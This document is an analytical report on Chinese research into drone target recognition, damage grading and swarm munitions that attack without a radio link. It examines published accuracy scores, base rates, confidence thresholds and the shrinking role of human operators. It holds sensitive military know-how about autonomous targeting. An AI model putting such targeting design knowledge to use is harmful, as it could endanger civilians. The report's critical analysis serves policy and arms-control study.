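Two 2025 papers by the same three researchers at a Beijing Institute of Technology laboratory show what such test images look like. Both concern armoured vehicles seen mostly from drones.

Wang, He and Li (2025) assembled 2,388 images for *HSF-DETR*, the paper with the higher score. Drones took most of them from above, in desert, hills, open plains and forest, some through smoke. Specialists in military equipment drew and labelled the boxes. The researchers trained the software on 1,671 images, used 239 to adjust it and tested it on the remaining 478. It reached a mean average precision (mAP) of 96.6% under the usual half-overlap rule and 70.6% under the stricter averaged rule.

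The researchers say they study "special vehicles", which they define to include fire trucks, ambulances and engineering vehicles as well as tanks and mobile radars. But their images have only two labels, "tank" for the vehicle body and "turret" for the turret, so the 96.6% is an average over two parts of the same kind of vehicle. Software with these labels can only leave an ambulance unlabeled or wrongly label it a tank, and the score reflects the risk of that error only to the extent that ambulances appear in the 478 pictures.

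Wang and colleagues also report some failures. Their software found only two of the five tanks in one low-light picture. In thick smoke, it found the tanks and turrets but also flagged objects that were not there. It did better than the two rival detectors they tried in both cases, but the missed tanks and false detections would matter more to a munition crew.

The same team used harder material in *A Lightweight Multi-Scale Context Detail Network for Efficient Target Detection* (Wang, He and Li, 2025), which labels tanks and soldiers in 4,616 images from footage of the Russia–Ukraine war and from military simulations. On 924 test images, the software reached a precision of 86.1% and a recall of 68.1%, so about one box in seven was wrong and it missed nearly a third of the tanks and soldiers. Its mAP under the strict rule was 40.1%, against 70.6% for the software in the other paper. Real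 war footage is probably part of the reason. But this software was also smaller, and soldiers are harder to see from the air than tanks, so the results don't show how much of the gap comes from the footage.

The "soldier" label raises the same problem as the ambulances, but in a more serious form. It is the only label for people, so the software must either label a civilian a "soldier" or ignore him. Precision and recall don't measure how often it makes this mistake unless the test images include civilians. A score like this one also doesn't address the Red Cross's objection to target profiles that represent people.

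Wang and colleagues state that they did the research "exclusively for humanitarian and civilian applications" such as search and rescue, and acknowledge that others could use it for military ends. In the same paper, they call the software "well suited for tactical deployment". Readers can take the first statement as their intention, but anyone who installs the software can use it to find the tanks and soldiers it was trained to detect.

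The scores in both papers come from running the software on stored images, not in flight. The researchers used desktop graphics cards, which are far more powerful than what a small munition carries. They write that they lacked the resources to try the smaller program on onboard computers. They mention in passing that "field tests" confirmed its ability to detect camouflaged and distant people, but give no location, number of flights or error rate.

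### The same design on other pictures

The most revealing comparison in both papers comes from an additional test of the designs on VisDrone, a public collection of about 10,000 images and 288 video clips filmed from drones, with 2.6 million labelled objects in ten categories. Its pictures show ordinary streets, many of them crowded, and no tanks. Researchers around the world use it to compare detectors.

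The design that scored 96.6% on tanks and turrets scored 48.3% on VisDrone. Wang and colleagues present this as evidence that it generalises, because it beat the detector they started from by 0.9 points. But VisDrone has no tank category, so they must have trained the design afresh on street pictures. The 48.3% therefore shows how well the design learns a new task, not how well software trained on Chinese pictures of tanks would find tanks somewhere else, which is what a munition would need to do.

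Other recent results follow the same pattern.

| Source | What the software looked for | Test images | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Tanks and turrets | Own collection | mAP 96.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | Ten street categories | VisDrone | mAP 48.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | Tanks and soldiers | Own collection | Precision 86.1%, recall 68.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | Ten street categories | VisDrone | mAP 34.8%, precision 45.7%, recall 35.1% |
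| Best entry cited by Huang and colleagues | Ten street categories | VisDrone competition | mAP 65.3% |

All the mAP figures in the table use the half-overlap rule. *Vehicle Detection in Drone Aerial Views Based on Lightweight YOLOv10-IAD* (Zhang, Li and Yao, 2026), which covers detecting road traffic from small drones, reports 47.2% on VisDrone and 52.0% on UAVDT, both public collections. *Real-time vehicle detection algorithm based on UAV aerial images* (Meng, Ma and Huo) compares nine detectors on a third public collection, DroneVehicle, and reports scores between 74.5% and 77.8%.

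The nine detectors scored within 3.3 points of each other on identical images, while changing the images moved a single design's score by 48.3 points. When a brochure claims "96% accurate", it is therefore more useful to know which images were used than which software. A tank paper can also report a much higher score than a traffic paper without describing better software. A tank in a desert is often the only vehicle in view, while a Chinese street seen from 100 metres up can hold dozens of cars, vans, motorcycles and people, many of them a few pixels wide.

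Even researchers with military readers in mind often rely on civilian images. Zhong and Wang (2025), in *改进YOLOv8的无人机航拍图像目标检测方法*, published an improved detector for drone images in the weapons journal *Aero Weaponry* and tested it on VisDrone. A programme at the People's Public Security University of China funded the work, so the intended user may have been the police rather than the army. Wu and Tong (2024), in *基于深度学习的无人机航拍图像小目标检测研究进展*, reviewed five years of work on detecting small objects in drone images. They list military reconnaissance and the "capture and verification" of military targets among its uses, alongside traffic control, crop management and rescue, and compare the methods on VisDrone. A detector that scores well on VisDrone is probably a good detector, but the score doesn't measure whether it could tell an army truck from a farmer's.

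The shortage of military images that Barker described has eased, though researchers still complain of it. In December 2024 Bai, Yu and colleagues released 3,000 Google Earth images of more than 40 military sites in Asia, North America and Europe, described in *Construction and validation of remote sensing image dataset for fine-grained detection*. People drew boxes around 32,626 military vehicles and sorted them into five classes. Most of the researchers work at the military's Information Engineering University in Zhengzhou, and two also list numbered military units as affiliations. They say a lack of such high-quality images had held back research. But the images were taken from far above and the vehicles in them are small and blurred, so software trained on them would not simply carry over to a drone that sees a tank from the side.

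European researchers need military images too. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) calls the recognition of military vehicles "a considerable challenge" because most current methods rely on public images and on models already trained on them. A European Defence Fund project has gathered a new collection of military images, and the researchers tested eight off-the-shelf detectors on its aerial and ground views to find out whether armies still need large image collections of their own. An army that has gathered images during a war may have better ones than any published in a journal.

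### What a score leaves out

Testing on images that resemble the training images can raise a recognition score without improving the software. Consecutive frames of a drone video are nearly identical, so if one is used for training and the next for testing, the software gets credit for recognising a scene it has practically seen already. In *HSF-DETR*, Wang and colleagues report splitting their data 7:1:2 but do not say whether frames from one film could end up on both sides of the split. A fairer test would reserve all footage from one place and season for testing. The score would probably be lower, but closer to how the software would perform in a country where none of the training images were filmed.

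Test collections also tend to consist of pictures chosen because they contain a target. A drone on a search spends most of its time over fields, car parks and roofs, where the software should flag nothing. A test on 478 pictures of terrain suited to tanks does little to measure how often the software would raise false alarms over a supermarket car park.

For some objects, a correct label is not enough. Software that labels a burnt-out tank as a tank is correct by the rules of the test, but a strike on it would waste the munition and endanger anyone who had come to recover the crew. Chinese military universities study damage assessment as a separate problem. The ordinary definition of a false alarm also counts a strike on a dummy tank the same as one on a school bus, although striking the dummy doesn't necessarily harm a civilian. Huang and colleagues list cluttered backgrounds, camouflage,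 objects that hide part of the target and changes of scale as the main difficulties with ground targets, but they don't list decoys or wrecks.

Bad weather and poor light lower recognition scores, but it is uncertain by how much. Wang and colleagues write that rain, fog or snow can reduce accuracy by 35 to 60%, camouflage by up to 40% and overlapping targets by 25 to 45%. They give no source for these ranges, which are so wide that they are best read as an impression that conditions matter a great deal. An average score also depends on the mix of conditions the researchers happened to collect in the test set. If nine-tenths of the test images were taken in clear daylight, the average would change little even if the software were useless in the dark.

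A target's size in the image has a similar effect, and it matters more for a munition than for most aircraft. According to Wang and colleagues, targets in aerial reconnaissance often fill less than 1% of the picture. The weapon or its operator has to decide where to go while targets are still that small. Recognition gets easier as the munition approaches, but by then it has used time and fuel on the object and may have lost its radio link. An average over near and distant vehicles therefore overstates accuracy during the search and understates it in the last seconds.

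A munition's software also examines each vehicle in many frames, whereas a test usually counts each picture once. If the software wrongly flagged a bus in 1% of frames and the errors were independent, the probability of at least one wrong flag in 30 frames would be 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%. But consecutive frames look alike and tend to produce the same mistake, so the true probability could be much lower for most buses and close to 100% for the occasional one that resembles a tank from that angle. Designers can require the software to flag the same object several times before it acts, which removes brief errors but not persistent ones. The published image scores don't show how many errors are of each kind.

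### Five targets among 200 vehicles

Even a fair test on suitable pictures would not account for how many targets are present where the weapon is used. In the earlier example of 20 tanks among 2,000 vehicles, the scarcity of tanks lowered precision. With a smaller scene, we can follow individual vehicles and compare the effect of scarcity with that of better software.

If software finds 90% of target vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of all others, then in a scene with 5 target vehicles and 200 others it flags on average 5 × 0.90 = 4.5 targets and 200 × 0.05 = 10 other vehicles. Its precision is 4.5 ÷ 14.5, or 31%, so more than two-thirds of the vehicles it flags for attack are not targets. The 5% here is a false-alarm rate per vehicle, whereas some papers report false alarms per picture.

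| Targets in scene | Other vehicles | Recall | Others wrongly flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 90% | 5% | 4.5 | 10 | 31% |
| 5 | 200 | 90% | 1% | 4.5 | 2 | 69% |
| 50 | 50 | 90% | 5% | 45 | 2.5 | 95% |

In the second row, better software wrongly flags only 1% of the other vehicles. Wrong flags fall from 10 to 2 and precision rises to 69%, so about three in ten proposals are still wrong. The third row uses the original software over a battlefield with 50 targets and 50 other vehicles, where its precision is 95%, the highest in the table.

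The general formula is

precision = (*r* × *T*) ÷ (*r* × *T* + *f* × *N*)

where *T* is the number of targets, *N* the number of other vehicles, *r* the recall and *f* the share of other vehicles wrongly flagged. An engineer can influence *r* and *f*. *T* and *N* depend on the place, the hour and the enemy, and they can change during one flight if a column moves off the road and the evening traffic arrives.

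Wang and colleagues report 86.1% precision for tanks and soldiers, or about 6.2 correct boxes for every wrong one. By the same reasoning, if their software flew over country with a tenth as many targets and just as many things to mistake for them, it would produce about 0.62 correct boxes for every wrong one, and its precision would drop to roughly 38%. This assumes that recall and the tendency to make mistakes stay the same, but new country would probably worsen both. Real targets may well be much more than ten times rarer than in a collection of tank pictures.

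A munition that struck a random flagged object in the first scene would hit the wrong vehicle about seven times in ten. A weapon that ranks its candidates by score would do better, because real targets usually score higher than buses. How much better depends on the highest-scoring buses, which precision doesn't measure separately because it averages over all flagged objects.

### Moving the threshold, and who moves it

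When software gives an object a confidence score of 0.6, that means a 60% chance of being right only if someone has checked the scores against outcomes. In one street picture that Wang and colleagues describe, the software correctly marked three cars with scores of 0.94, 0.89 and 0.60, and a traffic sign with 0.56. A threshold of 0.7 would have removed one of the cars and the sign from the screen.

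The scene with 5 targets and 200 other vehicles shows how this affects a weapon. The settings below are invented, but Wang and colleagues describe the same trade-off as common.

| Threshold | Recall | Others wrongly flagged | Targets missed (of 5) | Wrong vehicles flagged (of 200) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 5% | 0.5 | 10 | 31% |
| Middle | 70% | 1% | 1.5 | 2 | 64% |
| High | 40% | 0.1% | 3 | 0.2 | 91% |

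Raising the threshold cuts the number of vehicles wrongly identified as targets from 10 to an average of 0.2, but the system then misses three of the five real targets. Whoever sets the threshold is deciding how many missed tanks to accept to avoid striking one wrong vehicle.

A weapon has to use a single confidence threshold, but an mAP score covers all thresholds and so does not reflect that choice. Researchers who report a single precision and recall have picked a threshold, often the one that best balances the two on their test images. That is a reasonable way to compare programs, but in a weapon it would treat missing a tank and striking a bus as equally bad, which the rules of war do not accept.

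Programmers, the buyer's staff or the crew could set the threshold. Programmers can fix it at the factory, where they know the test images but not where the munition will be used. If the buyer's staff can change it, they can take into account how many civilians remain in an area, provided they understand what the threshold does. A crew that can adjust it on screen knows the most about the scene, but is also under the most pressure to lower it after a target has got away. The Chinese papers do not specify who should set it, which is understandable in work on image recognition. Manufacturers of the camera-guided munitions on sale abroad do not say publicly who sets it either.

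How much the threshold matters depends on how a weapon divides the choice of target between operator and machine. If an operator picks the target from the raw picture, the threshold affects only which boxes might draw his attention. If he approves the machine's proposals, a low threshold gives him about 14 boxes to judge, 10 of them wrong. A high threshold gives him 2, and he may never notice the other three targets. If the weapon chooses targets within an area the operator has defined, nobody checks the boxes, so the threshold, rather than an operator, determines whether a doubtful vehicle is rejected.

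Raising the threshold from low to high in this example spares nearly ten vehicles on average, but the staff officer who sets it does not choose the targets and does not know which vehicles are spared or where they are.

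## Military university research on munitions that decide without a radio link

Recognition software classifies an object, but a munition that arrives after others have struck must also assess whether the object is still worth attacking. If its radio link is down, it must do this on board. Xu Yibo and several colleagues at the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a Chinese military university in Changsha, have published work on this problem since 2022. They began with software that grades the damage to a vehicle, added infrared images, and then let each munition in a group use the grade to decide whether to attack.

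### Grading damage from the air

Traditional damage assessment compares pictures taken before and after a strike. Software at a control centre has to align the pictures precisely, which is slow and hardly possible if the target has since driven away. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Ground Target Detection and Damage Assessment by Patrol Missiles Based on YOLO-VGGNet*, wanted software that could assess a target from the current camera view and run only on the aircraft's own computer, "without the participation of a rear control center".

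Their software finds a target, classifies it and assigns it one of four damage levels. A "normal" target has not been hit, a "slightly damaged" one still works, a "functionally damaged" one has lost at least one key part, and a "severely damaged" one has lost all of its key parts. For functionally damaged targets, the software also estimates which parts are out of action.

The researchers chose tanks, radars, supply vehicles and tents as targets. Unlike tanks, trucks are common in civilian use, and displaced families and field hospitals use tents. Every tent in a simulated scene is military because the designer put it there as a target. In a real scene, the software could classify a tent as standing and undamaged, and so still worth attacking, without any information about who is using it.

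The team generated all the images in a simulation they built with Unity, a video game engine. They used 1,250 images for detection and another 1,000 for grading damage. The damage set had 250 images of each kind of target, and they kept 50 of each 250 for testing, so each test image counts for two percentage points of the score for its kind of target.

The researchers report that their grading was 16.0% more accurate than the traditional before-and-after comparison and 8.8% more accurate than an earlier method that also learns from examples. It is unclear whether these are relative gains or percentage points. If the traditional method was right half the time, "16% more accurate" could mean 58% or 66%. The software correctly judged the state of a target's key parts 72% of the time, on pictures from the same simulator that had supplied its training images. Guessing would be right half the time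 if working and destroyed parts were equally common in the test.

*Applied Sciences*, the journal that published the paper by Xu and colleagues, also publishes its reviewers' comments. One reviewer wrote that the paper contained "serious flaws" and objected that it used a synthetic data set without adequately examining what this meant for the results. That reviewer accepted the revised version. The other reviewer liked the paper but asked whether sending the images elsewhere for processing might be more efficient than processing them on the aircraft. This reviewer also mentioned reports that Ukraine had drawn Russian strikes onto wooden copies of its HIMARS rocket launchers, and asked whether such copies would fool the software. The paper appeared 24 days after submission.

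In the published conclusion, the researchers list two limitations. Errors may increase as the viewing angle gets lower, and the software is less accurate on the less important parts of a target. They promise to work on "ground interference" but don't mention decoys or the lack of real photographs.

Training on simulated images is a bigger problem for assessing damage than for recognising targets. A tank has roughly the same shape in a simulator as in a photograph, but the simulator's designers decide what a destroyed tank looks like, and the software learns their version. A real tank's appearance can be misleading. A hit that leaves only a small hole in the armour can kill the crew, a crew can abandon an undamaged tank that has run out of fuel, and a scorched tank with its outer fittings torn off may still be able to fire. A person with a good picture might also misjudge these cases, but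 could have other information, such as a radio report that the crew had fled.

### Adding infrared

*Ground Target Recognition and Damage Assessment of Patrol Missiles* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same basic method but combines visible-light images with infrared ones. The method is intended for attacks by several munitions on moving targets with strong defences. One hit may not be enough for such a target, so later munitions must assess the damage from earlier ones. Infrared could plausibly help, because a burning vehicle is much hotter than its surroundings.

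This time the team reports that damage grading was 19% more accurate than with traditional image comparison and 10.3% more accurate than with a learning-based method, again the two kinds of baseline. These gains are slightly larger than in 2022, but they would show the value of infrared only if both papers used the same test images, and the researchers do not present the figures as a comparison with their own earlier software. They also say that infrared "significantly improves" the detection of moving targets, but the abstract contains no figure for this.

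In the English abstract, Xu and colleagues attribute these results to "simulation experiments", but in the Chinese one they write only of "experimental results" (实验结果), which a reader could easily take to mean flight tests. If the infrared images were also simulated, the benefit of infrared depends on how hot the simulator's designers assumed a wreck to be and how quickly they assumed it cools, since a tank that burned out a week earlier may be as cold as a truck parked overnight.

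### Each munition decides for itself

The work moved from judging targets to attacking them in December 2024, when Xu, Yan and colleagues published *Autonomous Attack Decision-making of Missile Swarm on Ground Targets* in *Acta Armamentarii*, the journal of the China Ordnance Society. The paper describes swarm munitions that attack moving, well-defended targets without any communication. Any munition in the group can carry the recognition and damage software, and each relies on its own camera.

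The table gives the sequence in general terms and shows where a person takes part.

| Stage | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Someone sets the area and the kinds of target | A person, by implication |
| Search | The munition finds and classifies objects | Software |
| First judgment | The munition grades the damage to an object and treats it as a target or passes over it | Software |
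| Attack run | The munition looks again from close up and continues or breaks off | Software |
| Later arrivals | The next munition judges the same object afresh | Software |

The abstract doesn't mention an operator at any stage. The first row is inferred from the researchers' mention of a "mission area", since somebody must have drawn that area.

In this design, munitions respond to the state of the target instead of exchanging radio messages. If the first munition has left a tank in flames, the second can detect this and go elsewhere. The method has a gap when two munitions dive at the same undamaged tank at almost the same moment, since neither detects any damage. The second look during the attack run narrows that gap, because a munition that arrives a few seconds later can still break off.

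Without a working link, the software, rather than the crew, has this last chance to stop the attack. Its second look may well be better than its first because the target fills more of the picture, but the team designed the second look to check whether the target still needs hitting. A bus mistaken for a supply vehicle would easily pass that check because it would be undamaged.

Xu and colleagues report that in simulation the group completely destroyed the moving targets in its area and wasted fewer munitions than a comparison method, which the abstract doesn't name. The abstract contains no numbers for either result and no count of strikes on the wrong object. The complete destruction also depends on how many targets the simulation included and how hard they were to find.

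The sequence includes no person because the researchers assume that the munition has no communication link. Nobody can approve a target during the flight, so the machine has to decide on any attack. An army could instead have its munitions give up the attack when the link fails, but then it would not need the software. China's military planners and guidance engineers supply the reasons for wanting munitions that continue. The NUDT team takes that need as given and studies how well a munition could decide.

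### Why "already destroyed" is a choice of target

Suppose that a crew marks one tank on the screen and the link then fails. The tank is still a target picked by the operator. But if the munition carries software like the NUDT team's, it may classify the tank on approach as already destroyed by another munition and break off, with its warhead intact and perhaps twenty minutes of fuel left. If it then attacks a second tank, which nobody picked, the software's assessment of the first tank has changed an attack on a target chosen by a person into a search within an area.

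In *Target Weight Calculation Method Based on FAHP Method*, Peng, Liu and colleagues at the Beijing Institute of Technology propose a way to calculate "target weights" for drone swarm attacks, which express how much each target matters. They would set the weights before the first round of strikes and update them in real time with the results, and they say this can significantly improve what later rounds achieve. Because the updates depend directly on damage assessment, an error in the assessment becomes an error in the ranking of targets.

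If the software mistakes an intact tank for a wreck, the tank can keep firing and the munition moves to another object, which is probably a less certain target because a munition that ranks its candidates will have started with the best one. If the software mistakes a wreck for an intact tank, the army wastes a munition and may kill people at the wreck whom the laws of war protect, such as medics, wounded crew members or soldiers who have surrendered.

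Somebody also has to decide in advance which of the four damage grades counts as destroyed, and that setting applies to every vehicle, as the confidence threshold for recognition does. If a group of munitions stops attacking at "functionally damaged", it will leave alone a tank that can't move, even if its gun still works. If it continues until the tank is "severely damaged", more munitions will arrive while the crew is climbing out.

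Accurate damage assessment has a less obvious effect because targets are scarce. In the earlier scene, there are 5 targets and 200 other vehicles, and the software finds 90% of the targets and wrongly flags 1% of the other vehicles. If damage assessment never makes a mistake, every destroyed target drops off the list.

| Intact targets left | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
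| 5 | 4.5 | 2 | 69% |
| 3 | 2.7 | 2 | 57% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 2 | 31% |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0% |

Real targets drop off the list as the munitions destroy them, but the two wrongly flagged vehicles stay on it until something hits them. Precision therefore falls as the attack succeeds, and the last munitions to arrive are the most likely to strike the wrong vehicle. Once all five targets are destroyed, everything the software still flags is a mistake. Without damage assessment, some of the surplus munitions would hit wrecks. This wastes munitions and can kill rescuers, but it would draw some strikes away from the two wrongly flagged vehicles.

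An operator who saw five burning tanks would probably call off the remaining munitions. A munition without communication can't detect what the others have destroyed outside its own view. Its designers could make it stop after a certain time, or require a higher confidence score late in the attack. An army could also send fewer munitions than the number of targets it expects to find, but it would then miss some of them.

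### HG-STR and the 100 per cent kill rate

A second line of research, from Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, reached the news in 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *China's Alleged 'Find And Kill Them All' AI System Sparks Fresh Concerns*, a simulated swarm of 10 drones searched an area of 100 by 100 kilometres and destroyed all its assigned targets. The researchers reportedly call their algorithm, HG-STR, the first with the potential for a 100% kill rate. DroneXL (2026), a trade news site, called such a score "a claim about the simulator as much as the software" and stressed that HG-STR is a published algorithm that no army has fielded.

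*Autonomous decision-making method for integrated reconnaissance and strike operations* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) is the work behind the reports. It went online in *Acta Aeronautica et Astronautica Sinica* on 8 May 2026 and deals with how drones cooperate when communication is poor. Each drone keeps its own record of the drones, moving targets and search areas it has information about, and of how they relate to one another. It also stores earlier observations so that it can carry on when it loses sight of something. It uses this record to decide which target to attack and how much of its weaponry to use.

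In the abstract, the researchers claim three results, all from simulation:

- the swarm's task completion rate was 37.14% better than with traditional rule-based software;
- each decision took milliseconds, against seconds for a method that optimises the plan for the whole swarm;
- the swarm still succeeded in 94% of tasks when its radios had an extremely short range.

The 100% figure is not among them. It may describe runs with better communication, which would make it compatible with the 94%. If it does, and if the 37.14% refers to the same runs, the rule-based software would have completed about 73% of its tasks, or 63% if the researchers meant percentage points. A simple set of rules did fairly well, which suggests that the simulated task was not very hard.

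Zhang and colleagues almost certainly assumed target recognition and did not model it. They describe no cameras or images in the abstract, where targets appear as ready-made entries in each drone's record, and none of the 27 works they cite is about recognising objects in images. According to IBTimes UK, each target's entry contains its location and the damage still needed to destroy it. The simulator in HG-STR apparently supplies the remaining damage as a number. The NUDT team spent three papers trying to estimate it from pictures, with 72% accuracy for individual parts in 2022.

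The 100% kill rate is the share of targets that the swarm destroyed, so it resembles recall and doesn't measure precision. The simulation could hardly have measured precision, because the researchers and the press describe only drones, targets and areas to search, with no buses or other vehicles that the swarm could hit by mistake. A swarm that attacked every vehicle it met could also score 100% if it had enough munitions.

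DroneXL describes drones that use forests as concealment and account for ridgelines blocking the view, which makes the simulated battlefield sound more detailed than it probably was. The researchers name three kinds of entry: drones, moving targets and search areas. The article also says that the swarm keeps hunting after someone blinds its cameras. The abstract supports a weaker claim, that memory compensates for interruptions in what a drone observes. A target that disappears for a minute in the simulator is still the same target when it returns, but on a real road a different vehicle may come out from under the trees. Software tracking a tank there would also have to solve the recognition problem of deciding whether two sightings show the same vehicle.

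The speed of HG-STR is a weak argument for leaving people out. It takes 6.6 milliseconds per decision, according to IBTimes UK, far less than anyone needs to look at a picture. But a drone flying at 180 km/h takes almost seven minutes to cover 20 kilometres, and the simulated area was 100 kilometres wide. A person would often have time to examine a target while the drone was on its way, but is excluded because there is no radio link to send the picture.

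The press account refers to a human role once, in IBTimes UK's report that the swarm could carry out a single order of "seeking and killing all enemy targets". This is close to the arrangement in which an operator defines an area. However, the reports also call the targets "assigned" and "designated", which could mean that someone listed ten particular vehicles in advance and the swarm only divided them up. This is unlikely because the simulation included search areas, which drones wouldn't need if they already had the targets' positions.

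The NUDT team models what a munition sees but has each one act alone, while the Xi'an team models how drones share the work but appears to assume perfect detection. A weapon that combined the two approaches would also combine their errors. One detector by Wang and colleagues, for example, missed nearly a third of the tanks and soldiers in its test. A swarm with a similar detector would need several looks at each target to approach 100% detection, and each extra look would add to the risk of mistaking something else, such as a bus, for a target.

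### From a journal to a weapon

NUDT belongs to the armed forces, and weapons engineers read *Acta Armamentarii*, so this work is more than an academic exercise. As their papers' titles state, NUDT researchers have spent years on munitions that choose what to attack when nobody can reach them. The work may also have a route into industry. Both 2024 papers by Xu and colleagues list a technology company in Shenzhen among the affiliations, and the infrared paper also lists the Beijing Aerospace Flight Control Center. The company might build munitions, but it might equally have supplied the simulation software.

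The papers are much weaker evidence that any Chinese unit has such a munition. The reported results come from simulations. Xu Yibo is the first author of all three NUDT papers and Lu Huimin is the last, which would fit a doctoral student and a supervisor as well as a weapons programme. Universities reward publications, and a researcher can publish a method for attacking tanks that no army unit asked for.

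Engineers closer to production are cautious. In *Key Technologies for Loitering Munition Swarm Systems*, a review in *Acta Aeronautica et Astronautica Sinica*, Zou, Chang and colleagues (2026) call these swarms a "disruptive" force that the major military powers are racing to develop. Their first listed institution is the Xi'an Modern Control Technology Research Institute, a weapons institute, and others include Northwestern Polytechnical University. They write that the AI-based technologies still face challenges in meeting the demands of real combat, including complex battlefields, weak onboard computers and weak communication. They revised the review in late July 2026, more than two months after HG-STR went online, so HG-STR's perfect score in simulation had evidently not persuaded them that the problem of weak communication was solved.

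The absence of a published flight test doesn't show that nobody has flown a munition that decides without a radio link. An army that had a working one would have good reasons to keep it out of the journals, and a company could write similar software without publishing anything.

If the Chinese army adopted the NUDT software, it could still keep a person in charge while the radio link worked. The munition could show an operator its damage grade next to the picture, and the operator could decide whether the tank needed a second hit. Armies have long wanted faster damage assessment, which can save lives as well as munitions if it stops a crew from striking a wreck. If the link failed, the same software would make the decision instead of the operator.

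The abstract of the December 2024 paper does not specify what a munition does if it still has fuel after judging that everything in its area is destroyed. Zhu and colleagues described anti-radiation drones as destroying themselves if no target appears in time, but a munition that searches with a camera will nearly always have something else in view.

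## How Chinese guidance engineers describe the person's role

The university teams that wrote software for attacking without a radio link took the need for it as given. Engineers who design seekers, the sensors and computers that find a target and steer a guided weapon towards it, have written more about where that need comes from. They also publish reviews of what the next generation of seekers should be able to do, and four of these reviews vary widely in how much they discuss the operator.

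*Research on application technology of advanced photoelectric seeker* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2021) comes from the Southwest Institute of Technical Physics in Chengdu and received funding from an air force research programme. *Research and prospect of intelligent technology of optoelectronic imaging terminal guidance* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2023) lists affiliations with Northwestern Polytechnical University and two numbered military units, 93184 and 93129. *Analysis of Missile Observation, Interaction and Collaboration for UAV Swarm Application* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) comes from the Chinese military's Academy of Military Sciences, and *Development Status and Key Technology Analysis of Loitering Munition* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) comes from the 28th Research Institute of CETC, a state-owned electronics group. All four papers are about technology, not law or rules for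 the use of force.

### What "person in the loop" means to an engineer

Chinese engineers usually call the operator's role 人在回路, "person in the loop". They mean a control loop, in which the seeker measures the target's position, the weapon corrects its course and the seeker measures again. A person is in the loop if something he does is part of that cycle. The phrase alone doesn't specify whether he is steering, marking an object on a screen or approving an attack.

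| Review | Uses of 人在回路 | What the phrase describes |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 0 | – |
| Yu and colleagues | 3 | Foreign anti-ship weapons; foreign ground-attack weapons; an Israeli missile |
| Li and colleagues | 1 | A US Army project |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 | One way of controlling a loitering munition; a feature of munitions from 2000 to 2015; a limit on swarms |

Yu and colleagues use "person in the loop" in two senses. They write that foreign anti-ship and ground-attack weapons generally combine a person in the loop with onboard processing to acquire and track the target. Here the person helps the seeker find and follow a target. In their account of Israel's Sea Breaker missile, the datalink supports "person in the loop" decisions and mission planning in real time, so the person also decides what the missile should do.

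For weapons that attack aircraft, Chinese guidance engineers describe a seeker that acquires, recognises and tracks its target by itself. A pilot normally chooses the target before firing, so an engineer's description of what the seeker does can leave that choice out. The only other person who makes a decision is the pilot under attack, who does so while the weapon is in flight. Yu and colleagues mention that the computer of Russia's Su-35 fighter works out the best response to a threat and submits it to the pilot.

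Yu and colleagues survey foreign weapons to draw lessons for China. They refer to a person in the loop three times, all in the survey and none in their proposals. Huang and colleagues' review of airborne recognition software likewise mentions a human operator only when discussing foreign systems. This may be partly because Chinese engineers learn about foreign weapons from public material, and Western and Israeli manufacturers like to advertise the operator's control.

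### Three stages, and the person in each

Yu and colleagues write that no "fully intelligent" precision-guided weapon has yet appeared in China or abroad. They divide progress toward one into three stages.

In the first stage, engineers improve single functions such as recognising targets, navigating and combining data from several sensors, until the seeker has some of the cognitive functions of human vision. A person can still do everything that connects these functions. If the software recognises a tank, an operator can pick it, approve it or ignore it. All three ways of dividing the choice of target remain possible, and the foreign weapons with a person in the loop would fit here. But the authors already list "autonomous decision-making" for this stage, and they don't explain what the weapon would decide.

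In the second stage, the whole weapon becomes intelligent. It acts as an "independent" member of the combat system that can find, recognise and attack targets on its own, rather than merely depending on the forces that support it. The seeker then has all the cognitive functions of human vision. A person would still launch the weapon and, by implication, set where it goes (the operator-defined area) and what it looks for.

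Yu and colleagues don't list "select" among the weapon's abilities in this stage, but they discuss selection elsewhere. They write that a weapon that acquires its target only after launch will probably have several targets in view, and that an important challenge is getting it to acquire and automatically attack those of high value and high threat. They took this requirement from a 2015 American programme for spreading air combat over many cheap aircraft, and present it as one that any new missile will have to meet in future war.

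The wording is close to the draft definition in Geneva. Under the chair's capability test, that definition would probably cover a second-stage weapon even if an operator confirmed each attack.

The third stage is a group of weapons that "understand" the purpose of an operation, share out the tasks and cooperate, with what Yu and colleagues call a fully human ability to divide labour. The person contributes only the intent, which is less than in an operator-defined area, where he at least names the class of target. If the intent is to stop an enemy brigade from crossing a river, the group might decide for itself whether to attack tanks, bridging trucks or the men directing traffic. Yu and colleagues don't explain how the intent would reach the weapons or how anybody would check that they had understood it.

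The same paper lists six abilities that future seekers need. One is to make a plan for every member of the group "to maximise strike effectiveness" and adjust it during the attack. The plan must avoid threats to the weapons, but avoiding harm to civilians is not a condition. The paper mentions civilian ships and vehicles as things that make recognition harder, in the same lists as smoke and shorelines.

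Another of the six abilities is to learn from battlefield feedback and "evolve". That is close to one of China's 2018 criteria for a lethal autonomous weapon, the ability to learn beyond human expectations. But the engineers don't write that the weapon should exceed human expectations, and an expendable missile has little time to learn.

Yu, Li and Xie (2025), in *Review of intelligent technology in infrared imaging tracking systems*, expand Yu and Li's three stages to five, mainly by splitting the first. The first three stages now concern single functions, the fourth a whole system and the fifth a cooperating group. They place the field today in the third stage, so by their own account nobody has yet built a weapon that finds, recognises and attacks by itself. They name the fourth and fifth stages as the focus of future work.

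### Choices made before launch

Chen and colleagues never use the phrase 人在回路, "human in the loop". They write 发射后不管, "fire and forget", and apply it to missiles such as Israel's Spike, whose seeker locks on to the target before launch. The gunner picks the target and is then free to leave. Zhu and colleagues, who build anti-radiation drones, used the same expression for a weapon that selects its own radar after launch. A reader who sees "fire and forget" in a Chinese brochure therefore learns that the crew does nothing after launch, but needs another source to find out whether the crew chose the target.

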